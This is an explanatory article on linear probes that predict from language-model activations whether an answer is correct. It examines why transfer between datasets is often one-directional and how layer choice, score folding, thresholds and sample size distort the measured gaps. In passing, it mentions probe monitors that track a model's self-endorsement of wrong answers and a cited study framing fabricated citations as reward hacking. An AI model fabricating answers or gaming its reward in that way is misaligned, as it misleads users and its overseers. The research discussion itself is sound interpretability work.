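# Asymmetric transfer in answer-correctness probes: why training on dataset A and testing on B can differ from the reverse

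## Answer-correctness probes and how their transfer is measured

An answer-correctness probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer to a question is right. Such a probe could flag wrong answers with little extra computation. If one probe worked on every kind of question, that would also suggest that language models have a general internal signal of correctness.

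Researchers usually test that idea by measuring transfer: they train a probe on one dataset of questions (the source) and test it on another (the target). The results are mixed, and transfer can be asymmetric. A probe trained on dataset A may do well on dataset B while a probe trained on B does little better than guessing on A. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested every pairing of ten datasets and noticed one-way transfer from trivia questions to mathematics, but did not explain it. Most of the evidence since then comes from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because probing requires access to a model's internals.

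### From a question to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation or hidden state. Later layers build on this list, and the model derives its probabilities for the next token from the last layer. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) records 2,560 numbers per layer for each programming task, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code.

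To build a probe, researchers ask the model a large set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues mostly use a simple text rule, which requires the correct answer to appear before any wrong alternative, and they discard refusals. Code is marked by running it against its tests. Researchers then record the model's activation at a chosen layer and token, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the marks from the activations. The choice of layer and token affects how well the probe works, and Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the exact answer token, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

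What comes out is one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant:

score(h) = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights (the probe direction) and b is the constant. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability that the answer is right, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero gives a probability of one half. It picks the w and b that make the observed marks most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights.

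*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula, w·h + b, without regression. It averages the activations that go with correct answers, averages those that go with wrong answers, and takes the difference d between the two averages. The score is (h − μ)·d/‖d‖, where μ is the midpoint of the averages and ‖d‖ is the length of d. This equals w·h + b with w = d/‖d‖ and b = −μ·d/‖d‖. The probe uses the activation at the end of the question, so it predicts whether the answer will be correct before the model generates it. Training on 160 examples already gave robust results, and training on 2,560 matched the results from the full set of 48,540 trivia questions.

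Probes are judged by their scores on unseen examples because a high score on the training data can be meaningless. The code study has 444 tasks and 2,560 probe weights per layer, and with more weights than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training data perfectly, even if the correctness labels are random. A good score on unseen examples shows that something in the activations correlates with correctness, but it may be something trivial. In the code study, prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the analysis includes a version with the linear effect of prompt length removed from each of the 2,560 activation values.

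### What the probe predicts

Papers on "truthfulness" probes use at least three different targets, and it is easy to carry a result from one to another without noticing.

An answer-correctness probe predicts whether a model's answer to a question is right. The labels depend on the model as well as the question, because one model may correctly answer a question that another gets wrong. Each model's probe therefore needs its own training data.

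A statement-truth probe predicts whether a given sentence is true, whoever wrote it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed models sentences like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They excluded question answering, treating text such as "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value. After training on statements about cities and the negations of those statements, some of their probes reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-checked that transfer with a classifier that used only the wording, which scored 0.50, or chance. This supports their result for the statements they tested. But Marks and Tegmark chose facts the models had very likely learned, whereas many of a model's own wrong answers involve facts it has not learned. A probe can therefore succeed on their statements but have no truth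 signal to detect in those wrong answers.

Some experiments fall between these two. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and trains a probe on both. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own output where possible, and otherwise from the remaining answer options. The text looks like a model answering a question, but the labels apply to answers the experimenters supplied.

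The remaining target is self-judgement, the model's own assessment of whether its answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) measures it with a separate prompt after each answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?", and compares the probabilities of Yes and No. In one example, the model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 (it is 196) and then gives Yes a probability of 0.86.

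A model's judgement of its own answer usually agrees with whether the answer is correct, so a probe trained on correctness labels could score well by detecting self-judgement instead. Lu separates the two by collecting correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that detects correctness should give the rejected correct answers higher scores. Across four models of up to 14 billion parameters, directions computed from correctness labels alone gave the endorsed wrong answers higher scores in all eight tests across domains. Training on correctness labels therefore does not guarantee that a probe detects correctness. Lu selected cases in which the model's Yes or No was confident, so the results do not show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

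A model's judgement of its own answer can also be right or wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) scores whether a program passes its tests separately from whether the model's verdict on the program is correct. If the program fails and the model outputs No, the verdict is correct even though the program is not.

### AUROC and balanced accuracy

Suppose a probe gives these scores to five answers:

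| Answer | Mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2.1 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.4 |
| 4 | right | −0.3 |
| 5 | wrong | −1.2 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Three correct answers and two wrong ones form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe orders five of these pairs properly but scores answer 4 below answer 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ordering gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank wrong answers higher.

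Balanced accuracy requires a threshold, a score above which the probe classifies an answer as correct. It is the average of the share of correct answers above the threshold and the share of wrong answers below it. With the threshold at zero, two of the three correct answers and one of the two wrong ones are on the correct side of it, so balanced accuracy is (0.67 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.58. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increases balanced accuracy to 0.83, with the same probe and scores.

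The choice of measure can change whether a probe appears to transfer. Suppose all five scores rise by 1.5, as could happen when the target dataset has another topic or format and its activations sit elsewhere along the probe direction. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But every score is now above zero, so the probe classifies all five answers as correct and balanced accuracy drops to 0.50, which is chance level. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use AUROC because it does not depend on a particular threshold. Marks and Tegmark report accuracy, but they subtract the average activation from their data and fit probes without the constant b, which guards against this kind of shift.

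Plain accuracy, the share of answers that the probe classifies correctly, can also be high simply because most of the model's answers are right or most are wrong. The models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested answered between 10.7% and 44.3% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and between 45.8% and 80.3% on questions about which country a city is in. For the weakest model on GSM8K, a probe that calls every answer wrong would be 89.3% accurate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the target dataset's more common class. On that scale, its Llama probes averaged 18.9 points in-domain (trained and tested on different examples from the same dataset) and 15.2 points under transfer. AUROC and balanced accuracy need no such correction, since a constant guess scores 0.5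 on both, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

When AUROC compares correct and incorrect answers to different questions, a probe can score well just by recognising which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, where recognising difficulty cannot help.

### The transfer matrix and the direction gap

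With several datasets, researchers train a probe on each and test it on all of them. The table of results is the transfer matrix. Here is an invented one, with AUROC in the cells:

| | Tested on trivia | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on trivia** | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| **Trained on arithmetic** | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The diagonal cells, 0.85 and 0.90, are the in-domain scores, and the other two are transfer scores. The direction gap from A to B is the score from A to B minus the score from B to A, so it is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20 from trivia to arithmetic and −0.20 from arithmetic to trivia.

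Both in-domain scores in the example are high, but they are weak evidence of what the other cells contain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports an in-domain AUROC of 0.947 for a probe at the exact answer token, yet a general truthfulness probe applied to detecting fabrications gave results indistinguishable from those of a probe that used no labels.

Published transfer matrices differ in layout. *TriLens* (2026), on a detector of wrong answers, puts the source in the rows and the target in the columns, as above. Marks and Tegmark do the reverse, and a reader who misses this will get the sign of every gap wrong. Averages can also hide the gap. *TriLens* gives a mean of 0.848 over all twelve transfers among four datasets, but that mean includes both directions of every pair, so it would be the same if each pair swapped its two scores. The row averages, which range from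 0.826 to 0.863, show which datasets make better sources.

Transfer may well work better when two datasets are similar, but similarity cannot explain a gap between the two transfer directions. Trivia and arithmetic are equally similar whichever one the probe is trained on, so if the transfer score depended only on similarity, both directions would get the same score. The angle between the probe directions w_A and w_B cannot explain the gap either, because it is the same in both orders. In the invented matrix, the two transfer scores average 0.65, and each lies 0.10 away from that average. Similarity could account for the average, but explaining the 0.10 deviations requires a factor that changes when source and target are swapped.

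Measured gaps are never exactly zero, and small ones may be noise. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found standard deviations below 0.035 when they repeated their tests of trivia-trained probes over five splits of the data, so a gap of 0.20 would need an explanation, but a gap of 0.03 might not. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) offers a more formal test, developed for a different problem (how fine-tuning on one dataset affects performance on another). Its null hypothesis is that the two directions are equal. It resamples the data to put an interval around each difference, then counts the pairs whose interval excludes zero. Shuffling the cells of the matrix would be the wrong comparison, because a shuffled matrix is itself asymmetric.

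One-way transfer also occurs in probes that predict something other than correctness. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains probes to predict how many tokens a model has left to write. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat the target dataset's baseline in 29 of 44 transfers, while probes trained on synthetic counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. At least part of the explanation may therefore apply to linear probes in general.

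The gap between A-to-B and B-to-A transfer has four main possible explanations. It may come from the measurement, if the threshold, layer or scoring rule favours one transfer direction. It may come from the test dataset, if correct and wrong answers lie further apart in some datasets and almost any reasonable probe scores better there. It may come from the training dataset, if some datasets contain shortcut cues, features that correlate with correctness there but not elsewhere, and a probe that relies on them fails on other datasets. Or it may come from the task, if models represent correctness differently in recall and calculation, and a probe trained on one task picks up part of the other's signal but not vice versa.

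## Reported cases in which the two directions differ

Orgad and colleagues mention the one-way transfer they noticed in a single phrase, "the asymmetric generalization from TriviaQA to Math tasks". TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, such as which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Math contains short word problems, such as how far Jim travels if John cycles 15 miles, Jill goes 5 miles less, and Jim covers 20% of Jill's distance.

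The experiment covers four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The other eight datasets include film roles, multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA), pronoun puzzles, inference between sentences and the sentiment of film reviews. For each model, a heatmap shows the score for every pair of source and target datasets. Transfer works best between datasets that need similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles form one such group, and the pronoun and inference tasks form another. Math belongs to neither group, so its link with trivia stands out. Orgad and colleagues suggest that such patterns may indicate hidden links between unrelated tasks.

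The paper's discussion gives no scores for the pair and no indication of whether all four models show the gap. The appendix reports broadly similar patterns across models, but also notable differences. The in-domain scores rule out the explanation that the Math probe learned nothing. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, probes at the exact answer token reach an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on Math.

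The two probes learned from different amounts of data, about 10,000 training examples for TriviaQA and 2,000 for Math. The instruction-tuned Llama gets 89% of the Math problems right, which would leave only about 220 wrong answers to learn from. That could weaken a Math probe, but this one still scores 0.95 in-domain, and the simpler probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached their full performance on trivia with little more data than the Math probe had. The comparison also has other weaknesses. Each cell uses the layer and token that work best for the target dataset, and Orgad and colleagues flip any AUROC below 0.5, so that 0.30 appears as 0.70.

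### Six transfers among three sets of factual questions

Large gaps between the two directions also appeared in a later experiment that involved no arithmetic. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 4B using 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google).

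Cavus and colleagues labelled questions more strictly than usual. They had the model answer each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and used a text-matching rule to compare each answer with the accepted one. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, so the probes did not have to classify questions the model got right only some of the time. They counted refusals as wrong, whereas Orgad and colleagues discard them.

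The probes also use an unusual input, the contributions of individual feedforward neurons, which are small units whose outputs add to the hidden state. Cavus and colleagues wanted to test an earlier claim that a few "hallucination neurons" indicate when a model is making something up. The model has 34 layers with 10,240 of these neurons each, so measuring every neuron's contribution gave them 348,160 numbers per answer. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + …, which sets nearly all of the weights to exactly zero. Only nine neurons kept a nonzero weight for TriviaQA, eight for BioASQ and four for NQ-Open.

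The AUROC scores for all nine combinations are as follows:

| | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on TriviaQA** | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| **Trained on BioASQ** | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| **Trained on NQ-Open** | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

A probe trained on TriviaQA scores 0.868 on BioASQ, while a probe trained on BioASQ scores 0.626 on TriviaQA, a gap of 0.242. The corresponding gap is 0.163 from NQ-Open to BioASQ and only 0.037 from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. Both large gaps involve BioASQ. Probes trained on the other two datasets transfer well to it, and the TriviaQA probe even does better on its biomedical questions than on unseen trivia. The BioASQ probe has the two worst transfer scores in the table, despite having by far the best in-domain score, 0.969.

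Cavus and colleagues report a second run of the in-domain experiments, in which the NQ-Open score was 0.628 instead of 0.702, a change of 0.074. They attribute the difference to variation in which neurons the fit selects. The 0.037 gap between transfer directions is well within that variation, but the 0.163 gap is about twice as large as the change between runs, and the 0.242 gap is more than three times as large. Since the paper gives each transfer score only once, the TriviaQA–BioASQ gap is the most reliable of the three.

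The gap between the two directions for NQ-Open and BioASQ shrinks from 0.163 in AUROC to 0.040 in balanced accuracy. The NQ-Open probe has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 0.540. The BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy is at chance level, 0.500 on NQ-Open and 0.502 on TriviaQA, although by AUROC it ranks answers somewhat better than chance. The gap for TriviaQA and BioASQ is slightly larger in balanced accuracy than in AUROC, at 0.279.

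The number of neurons that two probes share cannot explain a gap between the two directions of transfer, because it is the same in both. Cavus and colleagues counted these shared neurons. The TriviaQA and BioASQ probes share four, far more than chance would produce, yet this pair has the largest gap. The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes share none, but the NQ-Open probe still scores 0.809 on BioASQ.

The probes also have more in common than the overlaps show. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 correlate strongly (above 0.7 in absolute value) with at least one neuron that the fit left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, somewhat arbitrarily. Two probes with no neuron in common can therefore rely on much the same signal. It is also possible that a neuron represents the ones it correlates with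 well in one dataset and badly in another. Cavus and colleagues give no transfer scores for probes that use all the neurons, so part of the gap could be specific to sparse probes.

### The same two datasets with a different thing to predict

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict several different things about the answers, using the same pair of datasets. Their results therefore test whether the gap between the two directions is a fixed property of the datasets. If it were, it would stay roughly the same whatever the probe had to predict.

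The main model, Gemma 3 27B, first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt containing that answer and must say whether the answer is correct (Y or N) before giving a second one. The probe reads the layer 30 activation at the line break directly after the first answer. Because the model processes text from left to right, this activation cannot depend on the instructions that follow.

One dataset is again TriviaQA, with 7,227 questions. The other is MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kumaran and colleagues kept only the 3,395 "neutral" cases, because the model changed its answer in 30.3% of these but in under 4% of the others.

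The main probe predicts whether the model judges its own answer correct (Y) or wrong (N), and that judgement is often mistaken. On TriviaQA, the model accepts 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. On the MNLI cases, it accepts 54.7% of its correct answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones. The TriviaQA probe's scores correlate more closely with how strongly the model favours Y over N (0.91) than with whether the answer is correct (0.46). A second set of probes predicts whether the model's second answer will be correct.

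| What the probe predicts | MNLI to TriviaQA | TriviaQA to MNLI | Gap from MNLI to TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y or N, all answers | 0.934 | 0.587 | 0.347 |
| Y or N, wrong first answers only | 0.897 | 0.573 | 0.324 |
| Second answer correct, wrong first answers | 0.719 | 0.627 | 0.092 |
| Second answer correct, changed answers | 0.474 | 0.602 | −0.128 |
| Second answer correct, wrong first answers that changed | 0.477 | 0.547 | −0.070 |

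The first row has the largest gap. The MNLI probe does nearly as well on TriviaQA as the probe trained on TriviaQA, which scores 0.986. But the TriviaQA probe scores only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the probe trained on MNLI.

Every answer in the second row is wrong, so a probe cannot benefit there from detecting correct answers. The gap hardly changes, which shows that one-way transfer can occur in a self-judgement signal unrelated to actual correctness. This also matters for answer-correctness probes, because Lu found that training on correctness labels can produce a direction that follows self-judgement instead.

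In the last three rows, the gap shrinks and then changes sign, although the model, layer and datasets stay the same. The negative gaps are weaker evidence than the large positive ones because they are differences between scores just below chance and scores of 0.602 and 0.547. Still, none of the gaps in these rows is close to the 0.347 in the first row. The gap therefore depends on the combination of datasets and labels, and it would be wrong to say in general that "MNLI transfers to TriviaQA".

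Kumaran and colleagues also found that the two probe directions that predict Y or N have a cosine similarity of only 0.132 (about 82 degrees apart), yet one of them scores 0.934 on the other's dataset. As a control, the researchers ran the same tests on activations from the third token of the question and found no transfer for any of the predictions, so the probes evidently use information that develops later in the text.

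### The same three datasets in different models

The choice of model matters too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports transfer in every direction among TriviaQA, PopQA and ConfabQA for Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B. PopQA contains questions about well-known and obscure subjects, built from facts in the Wikidata database. ConfabQA contains 784 questions written for the paper, more than half of them about events after the models' training data ends.

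The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. To limit overfitting, they compress each activation to 16 numbers and then apply logistic regression. All scaling is fitted on the source dataset only. The margin is again the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the target's more common class. Retention is the average transfer margin divided by the average in-domain margin.

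| Model | In-domain margin (points) | Transfer margin (points) | Retention | Transfers that beat the majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Llama probes keep most of their performance on a new dataset. Gemma probes do well in-domain, but under transfer their average is worse than guessing the majority class. Qwen probes are only slightly better than that baseline even in-domain.

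PopQA is the harder target for transfer. On Llama, a probe trained on PopQA is 94.0% accurate on ConfabQA, but a probe trained on ConfabQA is only 79.8% accurate on PopQA. This is below the 87.3% that a probe would get by calling every PopQA answer wrong, and it is the only one of Llama's six transfers that scores below the majority guess. The gap between directions does not show up in retention, which averages over both.

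Gemma's probes fail by much more when tested on PopQA. Calling every answer wrong would be 80.2% accurate there, but probes trained on ConfabQA and TriviaQA are only 38.3% and 46.8% accurate. The ConfabQA probe must therefore classify more than half of Gemma's wrong answers as right. In the reverse direction, probes trained on PopQA beat the majority guess on both ConfabQA and TriviaQA. Measured relative to the majority guess, the two directions therefore differ by more than 41.9 points between PopQA and ConfabQA, and by more than 33.4 points between PopQA and TriviaQA.

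These numbers are not fully comparable. A margin cannot exceed the share of the less common class. For Llama, that maximum is 12.7 points on PopQA and 30.6 on ConfabQA, so even two perfect probes would have different margins. Llama's accuracy differs by 14 points between PopQA and ConfabQA, but subtracting the majority guess produces a 32-point difference in margin. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, so a shift in the activations could have caused Gemma's failures even if the probes still ranked PopQA answers fairly well.

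The Llama probes may also be detecting refusals more than wrong answers. The labels put both in one class, and Llama refuses nearly all the questions about recent events that it fails to answer correctly. Refusals make up about 92% of its incorrect ConfabQA responses, so the 94.0% transfer score on ConfabQA mostly reflects how well the probe separates correct answers from refusals. When the probe is trained and tested on PopQA, dropping refusals reduces its advantage over the question text only from 24.9 to 20.8 points, but the paper does not repeat the transfer tests without refusals.

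On ConfabQA, a classifier given only the wording, subject area and expected difficulty of a question predicts Llama's correctness with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for the probe. A probe can therefore score very well on ConfabQA by recognising the type of question, which may help little on PopQA.

### How common and how large the gaps are

Not every result described as "asymmetric" counts as a case here, because authors use the word in two senses. Some mean that there is a direction gap. Others mean only that transfer is uneven, working between some pairs of datasets but not others. Suppose transfer between trivia and film questions scores 0.80 both ways, and transfer between trivia and arithmetic scores 0.55 both ways. These results are uneven, but every direction gap is zero.

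The same matrix can show both unevenness and a difference between directions. The skill groups that Orgad and colleagues describe are an example of unevenness, while their remark about TriviaQA and Math is about direction. An experiment that trains on one dataset and tests on several can show only unevenness, because it doesn't include the reverse transfers.

Cavus et al. and Kumaran et al. report AUROC scores in both directions for a total of four dataset pairs. For the main prediction in each paper, the two directions differ by 0.347, 0.242, 0.163 and 0.037. Moreno Cencerrado et al. report standard deviations of up to 0.035. If two independent scores each had that standard deviation, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 (0.035 × √2). By this rough measure, three of the four gaps are too large to be noise, although the sparse probes of Cavus et al. vary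 more than this between runs. Excluding the self-judgement probe leaves three gaps, two of which are too large to be noise by the same measure.

These four pairs are far too few to show how often large gaps occur. All four come from models in the Gemma 3 family, and three of them share the same three datasets. Researchers are also more likely to comment on a striking gap than on its absence. Orgad and colleagues tested 45 pairs on each of four models and named one as an example, so it is unclear how many others have gaps of a similar size.

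A gap of 0.242 covers almost half of the AUROC range between guessing (0.5) and perfect ordering (1.0), and a gap of 0.347 covers more than two-thirds. In the three pairs with large gaps, the weaker direction still scores 0.587, 0.626 and 0.646, which is poor but better than guessing.

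## Differences created by the way transfer is measured

A gap between two transfer scores is informative about the datasets or the model only if researchers obtained both scores in the same way, and often they did not. The two probes may come from different layers or training sets of different sizes, and some measures treat the two directions unequally. These choices can change the size of the gap and sometimes its sign.

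### Layer and token

Orgad and colleagues choose the layer and token that work best for the target dataset. The A-to-B probe therefore uses activations from B's best layer and token, while the B-to-A probe uses activations from A's, so the two scores come from probes at different places in the model.

Their in-domain results for the base version of Mistral 7B show how this could produce a gap. Among the token positions they report, probes for MNLI (inference between sentences) work best at the end of the question, before the model has answered, with an AUROC of 0.88. Probes for Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) work best at the exact answer token, with an AUROC of 0.69. At the end of the question, even a probe trained on Winogrande scores only 0.51 on Winogrande.

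A probe trained on Winogrande and tested on MNLI must learn from activations that contain almost no usable signal about Winogrande answers. A probe trained on MNLI and tested on Winogrande uses the exact answer token, where both datasets have a signal (0.84 for MNLI and 0.69 for Winogrande). Transfer could fail in one direction and succeed in the other even if the two datasets shared the same correctness signal at the answer token.

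The choice of token is less likely to explain the asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, probes for both datasets perform best at the last exact answer token or the one after it. But the layer could still differ, which can matter a great deal.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained statement-truth probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" are nearly perfect in-domain from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes have an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they rank almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probes transfer well.

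Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal with two directions in the activations. One separates true from false the same way for all sentences, while the other switches its sign when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the sign-switching direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two directions, so its in-domain score does not show whether it will work on negated sentences.

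This reversal need not cause a gap between the two transfer directions, since a probe trained on negated sentences at layer 7 would presumably fail on affirmative ones at that layer too. A gap appears if the two directions are measured at different layers. If one is measured at layer 7 and the other at layer 16, their AUROCs could differ by nearly the whole range.

Probes for simple factual statements also peak in earlier layers than probes for equations, typically in the early to middle layers. At layer 12, a probe trained on equations with one operation, like "37 + 15 = 52", reaches only about 0.65 in-domain. At layer 25, such a probe averages 0.96 on three sets of factual statements. If researchers chose the layer to suit the target dataset, they might test the arithmetic probe on facts at a layer where it has learned little, and the factual probe on arithmetic at a layer where both signals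 are well developed. Facts would then appear to transfer to arithmetic better than the reverse, the same direction as the gap Orgad and colleagues noticed.

That explanation is plausible but untested. Poulis and colleagues studied statements supplied to the model rather than its own answers, and only in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. A common way to choose a layer is to compare the distance between the true and false averages with the spread within each class. They found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is best for all of them.

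A gap measured with one prompt may also be absent with another. Probes trained on two-operation equations transfer weakly to facts when the prompt contains only the statement, but the same transfer averages 0.96 when an instruction to assess the statement comes first.

### Folded scores

Orgad and colleagues fold their transfer scores at 0.5, reporting 0.5 + |AUROC − 0.5|, to count cases in which a signal is present but reversed. This is a reasonable test of whether the information is present, but a generous measure of transfer, because a probe that ranks every answer backwards gets a perfect score. Folding would raise the scores of Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes from about 0 to about 1.

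Orgad and colleagues' data also contain strong reversals. On MNLI, the average probability that the base Mistral model assigns to the exact answer tokens has an AUROC of 0.02, which folding would turn into 0.98. This score is a logit baseline (computed only from the model's output probabilities), not a probe.

Two invented cases show what folding does to a direction gap:

| | A to B | B to A | Gap from A to B |
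|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1, raw AUROC** | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| **Case 1, folded** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| **Case 2, raw AUROC** | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Case 2, folded** | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

In the first case, folding hides a very large gap. In the second, it makes the worse direction look like the better one.

Folding replaces each score with its distance from 0.5. Two such distances never differ by more than the raw scores do, so folding cannot create or enlarge a gap. If the folded scores for TriviaQA and Math differ, the raw scores differ by at least as much. However, folding leaves the sign of the raw gap uncertain, because the higher folded score could come from a probe whose predictions are reversed.

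A related problem is that probes trained without labels can separate two groups of answers but not identify which group is correct. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online study of Llama 2 13B, used labels to choose the sign of such probes. Choosing the sign from the source labels is fair, but choosing it from the target labels amounts to folding.

### Thresholds

A probe's threshold comes from its source dataset and may not suit the target. For instance, the probes that Cavus and colleagues trained on BioASQ rank answers from the other two datasets better than chance, but their balanced accuracy on those datasets is about 0.50.

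A shift in the average activation can do this. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations on datasets A and B. When a probe trained on A moves to B, its average score changes by

w_A·(μ_B − μ_A)

If this change is large compared with the spread of the scores, nearly all answers fall on the same side of the threshold, but the AUROC stays the same.

In the reverse transfer, the shift is w_B·(μ_A − μ_B). The distance between the two averages is the same, but the probe direction is different. If w_A is nearly perpendicular to the line between the averages and w_B is not, the threshold will still work when transferred from A to B but not from B to A. Balanced accuracy can therefore differ between the two transfers even when AUROC does not.

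The size of shift needed can be roughly estimated by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. The BioASQ probe's AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA then corresponds to curves whose centres are 0.45 standard deviations apart. The best threshold, halfway between the centres, would give a balanced accuracy of 0.59. The observed 0.502 implies a threshold about 2.8 standard deviations from that midpoint. For the transfer from NQ-Open to BioASQ, the AUROC of 0.809 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.73, and the observed 0.540 implies a threshold about 2.0 standard deviations from the midpoint.

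The proportion of right answers in the source dataset can also misplace the threshold, because it affects the intercept b that logistic regression learns. If 80% of the source answers are right, b is higher by about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) than with an even split, so the probe is biased towards predicting "right" even on a dataset where most answers are wrong.

Subtracting the target's own average activation removes the shift and requires no labels. But it puts the threshold in the right place only if the target contains similar numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are right, the average lies close to the centre of the right answers, so a threshold there would reject nearly half of them.

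Thresholds cannot explain the AUROC gaps that Cavus and colleagues found. But a threshold that is off by two or three standard deviations could explain the poor accuracy of Gemma's probes on PopQA in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*.

### Sample size and noise

A small dataset causes different problems as a source than as a target. In the experiments of Orgad and colleagues, Math has a smaller training set and only about 650 test examples, while most datasets have 10,000 test examples. Winobias, a set of pronoun questions about gender stereotypes, has about 1,500 examples in each split.

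When Math is the source, the small training set can harm transfer despite the probe's high in-domain score. Activations may hardly vary along some directions across arithmetic problems, so the training data barely constrain the probe's weights along them, and the fit may leave small accidental weights there. These weights do no harm on other arithmetic problems. On trivia questions, however, activations may vary strongly along the same directions, and the accidental weights would then add noise to every score.

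When Math is the target, the measured AUROC is noisy. The instruction-tuned Llama gets most Math problems right, so the 650 test examples include only about 70 wrong answers. A probe with no information would have an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.036 on this test set and about 0.006 on the TriviaQA test set. Orgad and colleagues also report a larger uncertainty for Math, with in-domain AUROCs for this model of 0.95 ± 0.027 on Math and 0.83 ± 0.002 on TriviaQA.

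Folding turns this extra noise into a small bias because it flips scores that fall below 0.5 by chance to above 0.5. After folding, an uninformative probe would average about 0.53 on Math and 0.505 on TriviaQA. This favours Math as a target by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Cavus and colleagues saw much less run-to-run noise on their other two datasets than on NQ-Open. The scores were 0.974 and 0.969 on BioASQ, and 0.811 and, in a separate repeat, 0.820 on TriviaQA.

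Cavus and colleagues also refitted each probe on five resampled versions of its training data and measured how much the selected neurons overlapped. The number of neurons shared by two refits, divided by the number selected by either, averaged 0.69 for BioASQ, 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.45 for NQ-Open. BioASQ is the worst source of the three but has the most stable selection of neurons, so it is hard to attribute its poor transfer to an unlucky fit. Still, stable in-domain scores do not guarantee stable transfer scores, because two sets of neurons can perform equally well on the dataset that produced them but differently on others.

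These three probes may also have different numbers of training examples, because the filter for consistently right or wrong answers may remove more questions from one dataset than from another.

### Testing a matrix for asymmetry

The test in *A helps B while B hurts A* can help separate real gaps from noise. The study fine-tunes language models on mixtures of eight task types and estimates how much each type raises or lowers accuracy on every other type. This gives 56 effects, one in each direction for 28 pairs of task types.

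For each pair, the analysis subtracts one effect from the other and uses bootstrapping to compute a 95% interval for the difference. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and recalculates the difference for each sample. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. On Qwen3-32B, the largest difference is 8.16 percentage points, with an interval from 5.71 to 10.51.

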